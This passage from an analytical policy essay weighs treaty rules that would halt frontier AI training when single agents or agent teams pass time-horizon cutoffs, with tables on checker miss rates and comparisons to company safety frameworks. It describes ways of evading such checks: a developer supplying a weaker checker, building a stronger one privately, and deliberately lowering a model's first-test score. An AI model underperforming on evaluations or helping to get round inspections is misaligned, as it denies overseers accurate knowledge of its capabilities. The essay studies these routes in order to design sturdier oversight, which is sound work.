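The developer could most easily get around the rule by giving inspectors a slightly worse checker. If that checker passed 15% of bad pieces instead of 10%, the team's horizon would fall from 230 hours to 155 and training could continue. Inspectors would struggle to prove that the developer had a better checker, so they should also test the model with their own.

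### Rule 4: a lower cutoff for single agents

> The parties shall halt frontier training when any model, running as one agent in the scaffold described in Annex A, has a 50% time horizon of 19 hours or more. They shall review this figure every six months.

This rule allows for teams without testing them. The drafters assume a team gain G, the ratio of a team's horizon to that of its members, much as START I assumed a number of warheads for each type of missile. The new cutoff is

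160 / G = 160 / 8.5 ≈ 19 hours

where 8.5 is 230 divided by 27. The developer's agent has already passed it, so the halt should begin now. At the November growth rate, the best public agents would have passed 19 hours about two months before METR reported 27.

Nobody has measured G on tasks this long, and its value depends heavily on the checker. The table still assumes 27-hour agents and 13.5-hour pieces, and varies only the checker's miss rate, which is the share of bad pieces it passes.

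| Checker's miss rate | Team gain | Team horizon | Lowered cutoff | When single agents reach the lowered cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 16.9 | 460 hours | 9.5 hours | 5.4 months ago |
| 0.10 | 8.5 | 230 hours | 19 hours | 1.9 months ago |
| 0.20 | 4.4 | 120 hours | 37 hours | in 1.6 months |
| 0.30 | 3.0 | 80 hours | 54 hours | in 3.6 months |
| 0.50 | 1.8 | 50 hours | 87 hours | in 6.1 months |

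Changing the miss rate from 0.05 to 0.5 moves the halt by almost a year. The 27-hour agent exceeds rule 4's lowered cutoff only if the miss rate is below about 0.145. Rule 3's result changes at the same miss rate, because a team passes 160 hours exactly when its members pass 160 / G. Rules 3 and 4 therefore agree when the drafters have assumed the right gain, but rule 4 gives the wrong result when they haven't.

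The gain in the table stays the same as agents improve, provided the planner keeps the pieces at half the agents' horizon, but it would change under other assumptions. If agents fail most often at the start of a task, as in Ord's later work, the team horizon was about 166 hours and the cutoff would be 26 hours, which the 27-hour agent would only just have passed. If one piece in five is impossible for an agent, the gain is 1.6 and the cutoff should be about 100 hours.

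A false halt is therefore most likely when important work doesn't split well. The opposite error occurs when a developer has a better checker than the drafters assumed. An agent with an 18-hour horizon would be legal, but a team of such agents using a checker with a miss rate of 0.05 would have a horizon of about 300 hours. Building that checker is also the easiest way around the rule, and the developer could do it privately without breaking the treaty.

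The main attraction is lower cost. Inspectors would need tasks with well-measured human completion times of around 19 hours instead of 160. At the same rate as before, two human attempts at each of 50 such tasks would take 1,900 hours and cost about $600,000.

Shorter tasks don't remove the measurement errors, though. Under rule 4, the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 would have allowed training to continue, even though much of the interval that Cotra reported was above 19 hours. If METR's human times were too long by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the agent's true horizon would be about 12 hours instead of 27, and the team's would be 100 hours instead of 230, so the halts under rules 3 and 4 would both be mistakes.

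### Safety margins in company policies

AI companies have faced a similar problem in their own safety policies, because a model that passes a test today may become more capable later with better tools or further training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed five kinds of improvement: tool use, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several solutions, and generating new training data. It expressed each gain as the increase in training compute that would have improved performance by the same amount. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold one. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

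Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a new full assessment when a model's "effective compute", which combines training compute with better algorithms, had grown fourfold on relevant tests, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time for the second condition because it had no reliable measure of those improvements. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed were each worth more than a fourfold increase in effective compute, so a condition based only on training progress could easily have missed them.

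Version 2.2 also came close to rule 4. It set an early checkpoint at the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. Anthropic judged that a model below that level could not plausibly automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. A model that reached it would undergo fuller testing. The full assessment had to leave "headroom" for techniques that a moderately resourced group could apply to the model in the following months, for instance after stealing it. Anthropic did not quantify the headroom and admitted that estimating it was very difficult.

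Anthropic has since dropped these numerical conditions. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) instead requires a report on the risks of the company's models every three to six months, and recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models are safe. Its threshold for AI research is met if AI replaces all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. A company can assess a team of agents this way as easily as a single agent, but rival states could not use the approach as a treaty trigger without agreeing on whose argument was strong enough.

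Google keeps a margin but can change its size. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* promised early-warning tests with a "safety buffer" to cover the time between evaluations. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) sets alert thresholds that should give warning before a model reaches a critical level, and allows more frequent tests or different thresholds if progress makes the buffer too small. For a treaty, the alert level could be

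A = C × 2^(−m/D)

where C is the cutoff, m the number of months between tests and D the doubling time in months. With a 160-hour cutoff and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the alert level would be 90 hours for tests every three months and 50 hours for tests every six. The team that scored 90 hours on the mixed task set would then count as a warning.

None of these margins is an estimate of the team gain. The older figures from Davidson and colleagues don't provide one either, because they describe earlier models and measure gains in training compute, not hours. Newer evidence supports separate allowances for single agents and teams. METR's comparison and the other scaffold tests suggest a factor of about 1.5 for a strong single agent. A checked team could have a horizon from 2 to 17 times that of its members, though this range doesn't account for pieces that no retry will fix. If drafters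 applied both 1.5 and 8.5 to a reference-scaffold test, the cutoff would be 12.5 hours, less than half the horizon that public models have already reached.

### A cheap test that leads to a team test

Rule 4 stops training because of an assumed gain. The parties could instead use the lower number to decide which models need a team test.

> When any model, running as one agent in a scaffold that Annex B lists or that its developer uses, has a 50% time horizon of 10 hours or more, the developer shall give inspectors its best team software within 14 days. Inspectors shall test the model in teams within 60 days. The parties shall halt frontier training if a team's horizon is 160 hours or more, or if the developer prevents inspectors from finishing the test.

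The first number can be lower than in rule 4 because a mistake at this stage leads only to an unnecessary test. Ten hours roughly matches a checker with a miss rate of 0.05. The fictional developer easily passes the first stage. Its team then triggers a halt if the team's horizon on Annex C's tasks is 230 hours, but not if it is 90. The team stage therefore depends on the choice of tasks, as rule 3 does.

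The savings come from models that never need the second stage. If inspectors screened forty models a year and ten reached 10 hours, the team tests would cost $36 million instead of $144 million, excluding the cost of human timings. Even single-agent tests strain current evaluators. In May 2026 METR said it had no horizon for some recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, and cited its limited capacity.

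Companies already test in stages. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), every covered model goes through automated tests, and a result that may indicate a dangerous ability can lead to a "deep dive" with outside experts or expensive laboratory studies. OpenAI treats what any single attempt draws out of a model as a lower bound on what people may later achieve with it. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI first judged that its Astra model might reach the critical level for cyberattacks, then ran more evaluations and concluded that it had reached that level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that OpenAI was replacing the 2025 framework, so its details may change.

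The European code of practice has a similar structure. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code*, a law firm's summary, describes lighter tests throughout a model's life and a full assessment before release, with a safety margin for gaps in the tests. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a company policy written in the code's terms, also sets points in development when lighter and full evaluations are due. These policies use the second stage to learn more about the same model, whereas the treaty rule would also switch from measuring an agent to measuring a team.

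The treaty also needs to account for growth in horizons during the delay between the stages. At the November rate, horizons grow by almost half in 60 days, so the parties could freeze frontier training during the team test or lower the team cutoff from 160 hours to about 110. The last part of the clause removes any benefit from stalling. Anthropic's 2025 policy similarly treated a model as having crossed a threshold if the company could not show otherwise.

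The first stage would still miss some dangerous teams. In formal mathematics, where a proof checker rejects every wrong step, agents with a five-hour horizon might finish a proof that would take a person months, as long as they could handle each part. Inspectors could look for such cases by testing teams built from a few randomly chosen models with horizons below 10 hours. The parties could also borrow from OpenAI's 2025 framework, which covers any agentic system that substantially extends what AI can do, even if OpenAI uses it only internally. A developer would then have to report an unusually capable team regardless of how its members scored individually.

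The easiest way around the two-stage rule is to make the model do badly in the first test, so that inspectors never ask to test the agent team. The first test's low threshold makes this harder to hide. Under rule 4, the developer would have to lower its result from 27 hours to just under 19, which could pass for ordinary measurement error. Under the two-stage rule, it would have to get the result below 10 hours, and inspectors could compare that with the same model's performance for paying customers.
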